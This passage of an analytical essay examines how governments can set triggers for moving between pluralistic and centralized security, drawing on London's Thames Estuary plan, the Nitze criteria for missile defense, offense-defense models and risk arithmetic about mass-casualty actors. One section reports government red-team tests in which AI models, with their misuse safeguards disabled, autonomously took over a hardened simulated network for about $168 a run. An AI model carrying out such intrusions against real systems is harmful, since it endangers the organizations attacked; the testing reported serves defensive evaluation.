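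London's plan has run for longer. Its tidal defenses protect 1.42 million people and property worth £321 billion, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's review of the plan's first decade. They include the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that close against storm tides. The agency and its partners first published the plan in 2012. They agreed how high the defenses should eventually be but left the dates adjustable, so the faster the sea rises, the sooner the work happens.

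The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defenses, use of the barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, the river's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. It checks for change every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

One unusually clear tipping point is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The agency wants to stay within that limit because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance and for ships to pass. Higher river walls upstream reduce closures, so the agency needs to raise the walls before the average reaches 50. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures. A trigger based on a single year would therefore have fired because of one unusual winter.

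The 2023 revision moved two of the plan's main dates.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

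The upstream date moved earlier because of higher expected water levels. The 2021 review had expected this change, since the agency was using higher estimates of both sea-level rise and ordinary spring tides. The number of closures had not yet risen by a statistically significant amount, so the agency would still have been waiting if it had relied only on the performance signpost. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) also connects the earlier date to more frequent use of the barrier as the sea rises, though it notes that sea level was rising about as fast as the original plan expected.

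By contrast, the decision about the barrier moved forward by a decade only because the lead time grew, while the tipping point stayed the same. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* keeps 2070 as the date for a working replacement but allows 30 years instead of 20 to deliver it, so that planning and approval can finish before construction starts.

Much of the lead time is spent on work other than building. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives the agency until 2025 to set out who is legally responsible for raising each flood defense. Councils and owners then have until 2030 to help produce a plan for the work. A security authority would similarly need time for legal work, negotiation, recruitment and testing. Planners who count only the time needed to install cameras or train inspectors will put the decision node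 too late.

The schedule may be about to change again. In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*, its collection of documents on the plan. Eleven days later the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, in *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that Britain will need the new barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change. That would move the date from 2070 to 2050, and with 30 years of lead time the decision would have been due in 2020. If this second-hand report is right, London has to build faster than it planned or accept more risk for a while, even though it has one of the world's best-known adaptive plans.

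### Calculating the trigger

Sea level rises by millimeters a year, so a planner who is a year late loses little. Technology can change much faster. When a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the trigger level has to account for compounding.

Let $F$ be the failure level, the value at which the present arrangement reaches its tipping point. The quantity multiplies by $g$ every year, the new arrangement has a lead time of $L$ years, and measurements reach decision-makers $D$ years after the events they describe. A government has to decide $L$ years before the quantity reaches $F$, when its true value is $F/g^L$. The newest figure on anyone's desk at that moment is $D$ years older, and therefore smaller still. So the trigger is

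$$\text{trigger} = \frac{F}{g^{\,L+D}}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose pluralistic security would fail once 3,200 groups could cause mass casualties. The number of such groups doubles every year, a new arrangement takes four years to build, and the count is always one year old. The trigger must then allow for five doublings, which puts it at $3{,}200/2^5$, or 100 groups. When officials read the figure of 100, the true number is already 200. It doubles four more times while they build the new arrangement, and reaches 3,200 just as the arrangement starts to work.

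At 1/32 of the failure level, the present arrangement will appear to be working well. An official who waits for a visible problem before acting will be about four years too late.

The table gives the trigger as a share of the failure level for other growth rates and delays.

| Yearly growth | 2 years of lead time and delay | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 91 percent | 78 percent | 61 percent |
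| 25 percent | 64 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent |
| 100 percent (doubling) | 25 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent |

When a problem grows slowly, people can watch it develop and respond when it is well advanced. If it doubles every year and lead time and delay total ten years, they would have to act at about a thousandth of the dangerous level, when few would believe the figures and measurement errors could easily be larger than the quantity itself.

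The formula also works for a quantity that falls, such as the cost of an attack. If the cost halves every year, $g$ is one half and the trigger lies above the failure level. With the same five years, an arrangement that fails when an attack costs \$10,000 needs a trigger at \$320,000.

Sometimes the calculation shows that a signpost would change too late to be useful. If pluralistic security would fail with only 20 capable groups, the trigger in the first example falls to 0.6 of a group, so the decision is already late when the first group appears. Planners would have to watch something that changes earlier, perhaps the price of the equipment such a group would need, or prepare without waiting for a signal.

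An error in the estimated growth rate can make a trigger fire much too late or too early. Suppose officials set the trigger at 100 groups because they expect the number to double every year, but it triples instead. The number passes 3,200 a little over three years after the trigger fires, and society spends almost two years without adequate protection. If the number grows by only 50 percent a year, the new arrangement arrives about three and a half years early. When that arrangement is a powerful central authority, society is exposed to the dangers of that authority for those years and gains nothing in return. Planners need to recalculate the trigger whenever they learn more about the growth rate.

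Shortening the lead time is often the best remedy. Suppose three of the four years go on reversible preparation, such as drafting laws and training staff, and only the last year on activating the new arrangement. Officials can then set one trigger at 100 groups to start preparing and another at 800 to activate the arrangement, which leaves one year for activation and one for the delay in the data. If the number levels off at 300, the country has paid for some preparation but has not had to activate the arrangement.

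Better measurement helps in the same way. If the number of groups doubles every year, removing a year of reporting delay raises the trigger from 100 groups to 200, which gives officials another year of evidence before they must commit.

### When the warning is shorter than the lead time

The calculation assumes that danger grows steadily enough for someone to see it coming. Bostrom doubts this will hold for the worst technologies. He thinks that postponing surveillance and global governance until a particular danger is clearly visible relies on a warning that people may not get.

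Treaties are slow even when everyone can see the threat. People have to explain why they want an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. One reluctant country can delay the rest for decades, and another may change its mind in the meantime. Bostrom's main example is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Eliminating most of the weapons could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom allows that a greater danger might have produced a greater effort, but he considers that possibility a shaky basis for the fate of civilization.

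National surveillance might come sooner because the technology is advancing quickly and one government can act alone. Even so, he expects a sophisticated system to take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support.

The warning could be far shorter. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a popular blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have hours or days to respond. The warning could even be negative, meaning that protection would have to be in place before the danger was clear to everyone. This could happen if many people denied the danger, or if officials could not explain it publicly without telling attackers what to do.

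No trigger value leaves enough time to respond if the response takes longer than the warning period. For example, if the first sign of danger comes three days before a catastrophe and the response takes five years, even a trigger that fires at that first sign fires almost five years late.

Bostrom suggests building the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance and leaving most of it unused. That would cut the lead time from years to hours or days. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that someone could use for oppression just by switching it on. But he argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that frightened leaders would otherwise start in a crisis.

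That reply depends on the calm project having better safeguards and on the crisis project never happening, and neither is certain. Leaders in a crisis might remove the safeguards from the standby system, which would be faster than building their own, so having that system shortens the lead time for tyranny as well as for protection.

The timing argument is a good reason not to rely on triggers alone, but it does not favor centralization in particular, because air filters that are already running also need no lead time when a new disease appears. Bostrom himself recommends outbreak monitoring, public health capacity, better air filtration, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and background checks in some laboratories. He regards these as partial protection because each covers only certain dangers. A surveillance system would cover more of them, but it would also add the yearly risk $r$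 that comes with any center.

A trigger works for a threat only if the time between the first readable signal and the tipping point is longer than the lead time. Threats that pass this test usually spread through an economy over several years, as equipment gets cheaper, skills become more common or defenses fall behind. People can measure each of these changes through prices and records.

A sudden discovery fails the test, and so does a weapons program that nobody detects before the weapon is first used. Threats that begin with smaller attacks fall in between. Bostrom expects that losing a few cities to easily made nuclear weapons would create strong public support for surveillance. The first attack could then serve as a trigger, but more cities might be lost in the years before the system worked. If the first attack could kill billions, it cannot serve as a trigger.

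### A map for the two arrangements

A pathways map for security needs intermediate stages, because few governments would go directly from local defense to control over everything. The stages and times below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What people do | Tipping point | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense | Cities and companies protect themselves and keep reserves | Attackers improve faster than local defenders can respond | Already in place |
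| Watched supplies | Sellers check who buys the most dangerous materials and equipment | Attackers no longer need anything on the list | 2 years |
| Universal protection | Every district gets defenses against a whole class of threats | A new kind of attack gets past those defenses | 9 years |
| Control of one technology | Inspectors from several countries limit it to a few licensed sites | Unlicensed sites appear faster than inspectors can find them | 4 years from watched supplies, 6 from local defense |
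| Standby center | An authority tests broad powers, then locks them | Threats arrive faster than the authority can unlock its powers, or someone uses them without permission | 10 years |
| Active center | The authority monitors and stops dangerous acts everywhere | The authority becomes more dangerous than the attacks it prevents | A few weeks from standby, over 10 years otherwise |

Suppose a country has reached the watched supplies stage and expects it to fail in 2042. It can move next to universal protection, which keeps the country pluralistic and takes nine years, or to control of one technology, which takes four. The decision node is therefore 2033 for universal protection and 2038 for control. If the government postpones the decision until 2035, only control can still be ready in time, and the country will have lost the pluralistic route without deciding against it.

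If the tipping point comes in 2036 instead, the two decision nodes move to 2027 and 2032. A cautious government would work from the earlier dates, especially for actions it would not regret. It could start universal protection in 2027 and check its progress in 2032. If the work is on schedule, the government may never need to take control of the technology. If the work is late, the government still has four years to set up inspections.

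This order makes sense only if control is the quicker option, and Bostrom's point about treaties suggests that it may not be when every major country has to agree. If international control takes 15 years and better local defenses take 9, waiting rules out the centralized option first, so governments would need to open negotiations long before they knew whether they wanted the result. Realistic lead times matter as much as the signposts do, and London's planners got theirs wrong by ten years even for a structure that engineers already know how to build.

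Triggers are also needed for switching back from centralized to pluralistic security. Local defenders need time to recruit and train before they can take over, so a decision to dissolve the central authority has a lead time too. A trigger can allow for that lead time when the authority declines slowly, such as when officials miss more and more dangerous work, but not when a leader seizes its powers overnight. An expiry date on those powers takes effect without a signal, but it protects people only if somebody outside the center can enforce it.

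## The cost of attack compared with the cost of defense

Pluralistic security works only while defense can keep up with attack at an affordable cost. Costs are attractive signposts for whether this still holds, because an attack can become cheap well before anyone carries it out. But a government could track several costs, and they sometimes move in opposite directions.

### Three measures that can disagree

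The *cost per successful attack* is attackers' total spending on attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs \$1,000 and one in 50 succeeds, each success costs \$50,000. Defenders can raise this figure by stopping more attempts, but it doesn't include what they spend to stop them.

The *cost-exchange ratio* is what defenders must spend to cancel one more unit of attack, such as an extra missile, divided by what the attacker spent to add that unit. When the ratio is above 1, an attacker can force defenders to spend more than the attack costs.

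The *defense burden* is the total cost of an adequate defense as a share of what the defenders can afford to pay.

Suppose it takes \$3 of defense to cancel \$1 of attack. Judged by the cost-exchange ratio, attackers have the advantage. But if they spend \$1 million a year and the defenders are a thousand times richer, with \$1 billion to spend, a full defense costs \$3 million, or 0.3 percent of the defenders' money. More generally, if attackers spend $A$, defenders can afford $B$ and the cost-exchange ratio is $m$, the defenders can keep up as long as

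$$mA < B.$$

The table compares three cases, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Attackers spend | Cost-exchange ratio | Full defense costs | Defenders can afford | Defense burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs against a rich country | \$1 million | 3 | \$3 million | \$1 billion | 0.3 percent |
| One great power against another | \$100 billion | 3 | \$300 billion | \$100 billion | 300 percent |
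| Criminal gangs against a poor town | \$1 million | 0.5 | \$500,000 | \$200,000 | 250 percent |

The town can't defend itself even though defense costs half as much as attack, while the rich country can easily afford defense that costs three times as much as attack.

The cost per successful attack can also be misleading. If it fell tenfold in the same year that new tools made it a hundred times cheaper to cancel an attack, someone who tracked only the attackers' costs would wrongly conclude that defenders were falling behind.

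The defense burden is the closest of the three measures to the assumption that pluralists need. The cost-exchange ratio is still worth tracking because it determines how fast the burden grows when attackers spend more. Neither measure is useful for assessing a weapon that nobody can stop at any price.

### The cost test for missile defense

Governments rarely announce in advance which costs would make them change the way they protect their people. The United States did so in 1985.

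In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States stop relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation and rely on defense instead. He started a research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find out whether new technology could stop missiles in flight. His proposal would have replaced one security arrangement with another, although the choice was not between centralized and pluralistic security.

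The standard objection to missile defense was its cost. An attacker can aim a new warhead at any city, so the defender may have to add interceptors near many cities to offset it. American analysts had made a similar argument against an earlier missile defense in the 1960s. They calculated that the defender would always have to spend more to reduce the damage from an attack than the attacker would spend on extra missiles to bring the damage back up.

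Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control negotiator, made the objection into a condition for deployment. In a speech on February 20, 1985, he said that a missile defense had to be feasible, able to survive a direct attack, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that an extra unit of defense had to cost less than an extra unit of offense. If the new technologies could not meet these standards, he said, "we are not about to deploy them." The arms control expert Michael Krepon recounts this in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

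These *Nitze criteria* include most parts of a trigger. The signpost was the cost-exchange ratio, the trigger value was 1, and the action was to begin deploying defenses, possibly in about ten years. Nitze expected the transition to take decades and wanted it to proceed "at a measured pace".

Saving money was only part of the cost test's purpose. If interceptors cost more than the missiles that defeat them, building interceptors encourages the other side to build more missiles. A defense that passes the test removes that incentive. Reagan's May 1985 directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, which told officials how to explain the program in public, makes this argument explicitly in its cost criterion.

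The test also had a political use. Nitze and Secretary of State George Shultz wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, while officials around Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger hoped that missile defense would prevent a deal on such cuts. According to Arms Control Wonk, the ambitious systems those officials wanted could not pass the test, but they could hardly object to it because it was common sense. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes White House staff and Weinberger's subordinates who suspected that Nitze meant to trade SDI away.

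Estimates of the ratio conflicted. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics claimed, so cost was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. It also quoted a Soviet estimate that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the defense. Depending on which estimate officials believed, the trigger might fire soon or would probably never fire.

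By early 1987 the Pentagon wanted to deploy a first phase anyway, starting as soon as 1993. It would have had 210 satellites carrying ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground, at a cost of roughly \$32 billion to \$60 billion. The Pentagon's draft directive replaced Nitze's criteria with a requirement that a deployment be an integral part of the whole system the government eventually wanted, which almost any first phase could satisfy.

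Two National Security Council staff members objected in *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*, warning that abandoning the criteria could reopen the question of whether SDI was wise at all. But they accepted that Weinberger had a limited but legitimate point about fixed costs. Suppose tracking satellites cost \$20 billion and each interceptor costs another \$5 million. The first 1,000 interceptors then cost an average of \$25 million each, but one more costs only \$5 million. Whether the system passes can depend on which figure planners compare with the price of a warhead.

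Tobey and Steiner settled on what they called an uneasy compromise. The cost criterion stayed, but the staff deleted the specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance, which removed the number that had made the criterion a trigger. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*, Reagan is asked to approve phased deployment and to say he would like the first phase as soon as possible. Material attached to Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 261* still listed military effectiveness, survivability and cost-effectiveness as the criteria.

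The United States never built the system. The criteria may have helped to stop it, since they gave skeptics a standard the president had endorsed. Congress also had its own deployment criteria, which the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) covers in its review of legislation. But technical problems, budgets and the end of the Cold War would have been serious obstacles anyway. The episode is better evidence of how a cost trigger can fail. Nitze stated the threshold clearly but didn't specify how to calculate the costs, so people who disliked the answer could argue about what to count.

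### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Nitze's test compares the two sides at the margin, at their current level of spending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), asked how the attacker's chance of success changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment helps attackers when spending is low and defenders once it is high enough.

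If an invader and a defender each have only a few soldiers along a long border, the defender has to leave gaps, and a somewhat larger invading force can exploit them. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides no longer helps the invader.

Software can behave similarly. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a program has ten flaws, each side has the same chance $q$ of finding any one of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. The attacker needs at least one flaw that the defenders missed, which happens with probability

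$$1-\bigl(1-q(1-q)\bigr)^{10}.$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 percent |

Attacks are most dangerous when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws. If both are poor at it, the attacker usually finds nothing, and if both are excellent, the attacker finds nearly every flaw but the defenders have already fixed it.

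This complicates any trigger that relies on a trend. A government that extended the trend from the first two rows would expect defense to collapse, and might set up a central authority just before defense recovered. But a society has to survive the stages in the middle of the table to benefit from the recovery at the end, which may be impossible if a single successful attack is catastrophic.

The recovery also requires defenders to fix the flaws they find. If they fix only 90 percent of them, the attacker's chance in the last row is 68 percent instead of 10 percent.

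### Different opponents, different balances

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that an offense-defense balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals, not for a whole technology, and that it depends heavily on how skillfully each organization manages complex technology. She compares the value of an operation with its cost for both attacker and defender.

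Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. She estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders, although many people took it as proof that cyberattack is easy. She also estimated that each side saw benefits about a hundred times greater than its costs, so neither was likely to have decided on the basis of cost. Her estimates rely heavily on guesswork about secret programs, but the point about motives matters for a cost signpost, because raising the cost of an attack deters a thief more than it deters a government willing to pay ten times as much.

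*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test that illustrates her point about skill. Testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into the systems of two organizations. A water facility quickly isolated the intruders and shut them out, while a government organization failed to act on its security alerts. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they show that buying security tools does not ensure an organization can respond to the alerts. A signpost based on the price of defensive tools would not measure that ability.

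### The price of breaking into a test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has produced unusually direct figures for the cost of an attack. It builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks, and has AI models try to take them over without human help. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike an earlier range, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

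Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successes | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold much longer.

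Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model that failed 22 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of such a run. Even so, the change has been quick. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, The Last Ones, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts in AISI's tests.

The test left out much of what protects a real company. Zorz (2026) lists the main gaps in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had automated protection but no security team and no human or AI to respond to an intrusion. It had no real users or cloud services. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the models' own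 safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

Other omissions made the model's task harder. Most real networks contain old, neglected equipment that this one lacked. Zorz adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

The \$168 also covers only the use of the model, not the cost of developing it, choosing a target, gaining initial access or being caught. The absence of active defenders matters most for the cost per success, because defenders could force an attacker to make many more attempts. If they stopped 99 of every 100 attacks and each attempt still cost \$168, each success would cost \$16,800 on average.

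The cost of an attempted attack is a poor substitute for the cost of a successful one, because a cheap attempt is useful to an attacker only if it sometimes succeeds. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a test run of fixed length cost about \$85 with one of two Anthropic models, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models.

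AISI's figures show that one kind of attack is cheap under favorable conditions, but AISI did not measure what a company would have to spend to make that attack fail.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and security researchers access to its strongest models for this purpose. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the figures for November 2, 2026 by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

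| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in total | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed findings that were duplicates or that Anthropic withdrew | 2,073 |
| Listed findings that were valid and distinct | 5,276 |
| Valid flaws waiting for Anthropic to report them | 193 |
| Valid flaws reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Valid flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 percent of the valid flaws in the ledger had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 more fixes. At that pace, fixing the flaws already reported would take more than 50 years.

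Checking possible flaws by hand is the slow part. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, then have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and analyzed 34. He judged that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity.

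The ledger exaggerates the problem in some respects. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. It also counts a trivial flaw the same as a disastrous one. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The ledger is therefore weak evidence about defense as a whole, but good evidence that finding flaws now takes much less effort than fixing them.

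The difference between the costs of attack and defense may last. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AI systems do well when success is easy to recognize, as it is for an attack, but a defender often can't tell whether a measure worked. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, while a bad repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon thinks this will increase AI-enabled attacks while automated defense catches up. He still thinks automated defense is worth building, and recommends starting with low-risk uses.

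In the ten-flaw model, this is the difference between finding a flaw and fixing it. Better AI could help both attackers and defenders find almost every flaw and still leave attackers with many openings, because defenders would not yet have fixed many of them.

### Strong and weak defenders

Even if defense gains on average, organizations with little money or skill can fall behind. Suppose 90 well-funded organizations cut their yearly chance of a serious break-in from 10 to 2 percent, while ten poorly funded ones see theirs rise from 20 to 60 percent. The expected number of break-ins falls from 11 a year to about 8, but the ten poorly funded organizations now suffer about three-quarters of them. If one of those ten runs a region's water supply, its higher risk could matter more than the overall improvement.

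British experience in late 2026 fits this pattern. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The agency was concerned that organizations neglecting basic precautions now had less room for error.

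Subsidies can narrow the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts \$1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month program that gives these organizations subsidized AI tools, training and technical support. Such subsidies reduce the burden of defense where it is heaviest, without giving anyone the power to monitor everybody. But they make many defenders dependent on one supplier, which weakens the independence that pluralistic security relies on. They also cannot easily provide the skill that the water facility had and the government organization lacked.

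Some people doubt that the balance is changing much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology has often seemed certain to favor one side without greatly changing the overall result. A good reason to expect this is that both sides usually get the new tools. Events in early November 2026 gave this view some support. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

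Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks. This does not refute Tabarrok, because some attackers may only have changed their tools. A steady rate of successful attacks would also be inconclusive. The underlying balance between attack and defense could be stable, or defenders could be spending more every year to keep the rate from rising. In the second case, pluralistic security could become unaffordable without any visible increase in harm.

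### A signpost based on the defense burden

A usable signpost would therefore measure the cost of keeping protection at an agreed level. The design below adapts Nitze's test and AISI's ranges. No government is known to use it.

Testers would first agree on a standard, for example that an attacker with \$10,000 should succeed in no more than one attempt in 100. They would then attack a realistic network with the best available tools while its usual staff defended it. The defenders would improve their protection until they met the standard, and an independent auditor would add up the yearly cost, including wages, repairs, downtime, and fixed costs spread over a period agreed on beforehand. The defense burden is this total divided by what the defenders could pay.

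Testers should do this separately for well-funded defenders and for the worst-served tenth, and repeat it every six months with the newest attack tools. If the burden is 80 percent for poor towns but 2 percent for the country as a whole, the country can afford to pay for the towns' defenses. That budget transfer could solve the problem without the extreme step of creating a central authority with surveillance powers.

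A rising burden on the whole society should count toward centralization only if it continues after defenders have had time to adopt the new tools. Cheaper attacks alone should not count. The balance between attack and defense can reverse as investment grows, so testers should also repeat each exercise with both sides' budgets doubled. If attackers then succeed less often, heavier spending may get defenders through the dangerous period. If attackers succeed more often at every level of spending the country could afford, it has much less reason to delay centralizing.

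The trigger again has to allow for lead time. If a country could bear a burden of at most 32 percent, the burden doubled every year, and lead time and reporting delay totaled four years, the trigger would be 2 percent.

The method suits attacks that a society can survive many times. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds takes about 300 failed attempts in a row. For a weapon that could kill billions, even one success in 100,000 might be far too many, and no affordable number of tests could demonstrate a rate that low.

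For computer networks, the next figure to collect is the cost of defending Zero Energy well enough that GPT-6.2 Astra usually fails. If a few updates and an alert security team are enough, the \$168 attack is weak evidence against pluralistic security. If the defenders need to rebuild the network every few months, most organizations could not afford to do the same.

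## The number of actors able to cause mass casualties

A government that relies on pluralistic security has to track how many actors could carry out an attack as well as what an attack costs. A \$1,000 method is far more dangerous if any science student can use it than if it requires a skill that only 20 people have.

The relevant count is of people, groups and states with *mass-casualty capability*, the practical ability to kill very large numbers of people. Knowing how a weapon works is not enough. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) counts only actors who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. Although designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, he estimates that only about two people could end civilization with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

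### People whom threats cannot deter

Most people would never want to commit a massacre, and fear of punishment restrains many of the others. The rest make up Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their possible motives. He has no measurement of the group's size but thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

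Almost no undeterrable people can kill on a large scale today, so the danger depends on how many people are both undeterrable and able to do so. Suppose that one person in a million is undeterrable, and that undeterrable people are as likely as anyone else to have this ability. If 10,000 people have it, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them is undeterrable. If ten million have it, about ten of them would be undeterrable.

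### From a head count to a yearly risk

Let $K$ be the number of able actors, $a$ the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then

$$\text{catastrophes per year} = K \times a \times p.$$

The product $Ka$ is the number of attempts a year, which is $N$ in the inequality $Npc > r$. The table uses invented values of one in a million for $a$ and one in ten for $p$.

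| Able actors | Catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 9.5 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 63 percent |
| 1 million | 0.1 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 10 million | 1 | Virtually certain |

A society that wanted to keep the risk near 1 percent a century could therefore tolerate about 1,000 actors able to cause mass casualties. But a central authority with a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe itself, as in the earlier illustrations, would lower the total risk only if there were more than about 200,000 such actors. Between 1,000 and 200,000, pluralistic security misses the target and a powerful central authority would increase the total risk. A narrow measure with little risk of its own, such as licensing one kind of equipment, would be a better response in that range.

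Sotos uses a similar model to estimate how long technical civilizations last. In it, $E$ actors are able to end civilization, and each has a yearly chance $P$ of doing so for any reason, including by accident. The chance of surviving $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ey}$, and the median survival time is about $0.7/(EP)$ years.

If each of 10,000 actors has a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, as in the second row of the table, the median time until civilization ends is about 700 years. There is a 1 percent chance that it ends within the first ten years. Sotos suggests comparing this ten-year period with the time needed to develop a defense. If the number of actors grows by just 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

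### When averages mislead

The model multiplies averages, which is a mistake if the people most likely to try are also unusually likely to succeed or fail. Suppose 1,000 experts would certainly succeed and 9,000 other actors would certainly fail, so the average chance of success is one in ten. With the same average rate of attempts, there would be ten times as many catastrophes as the table shows if only the experts tried, and none if only the others did.

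Long training probably stops many dangerous people from acquiring the ability, since few of them will study for ten years. But Sotos points out that someone might learn a skill specifically to end civilization, and that one such person is enough to invalidate his model's predictions. This is more likely when the skill takes only a weekend to learn. An easier method can therefore increase both $K$ and $a$, and a government that tracks only the number of able actors will underestimate the increase in risk.

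The risk estimate also depends on whether "one in a million" is a yearly chance or the share of people committed to mass murder. In the model, each able actor has a one-in-a-million chance of trying every year. The alternative is that one person in a million is committed to mass murder for life and tries once, as soon as possible. If 10,000 people are able at any time and each stays in the field for 30 years, about 43,000 will have been able at some point during a century. The century's risk is then about 0.4 percent instead of 9.5 percent, and the danger is greatest just after an ability spreads to many new people.

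Groups also complicate the count, because five people with different skills may be able to cause mass casualties together when none of them could alone. Bostrom gives the examples of al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. But groups are easier to detect than individuals. If each of five members has an independent 20 percent chance of giving the plan away, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one does. A weapon that one person can make alone removes this protection, even if the number of able actors stays the same.

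Sotos writes that survival times would be shorter if $P$ varied around its average, so he treats his figures as best cases. Uncertainty about a chance that all the actors share has the opposite effect. For example, a rate of 0.01 catastrophes a year gives a 63 percent risk over a century. If the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.02, the average is still 0.01, but the risk over a century falls to 43 percent.

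### Why halving the undeterrable group might help so little

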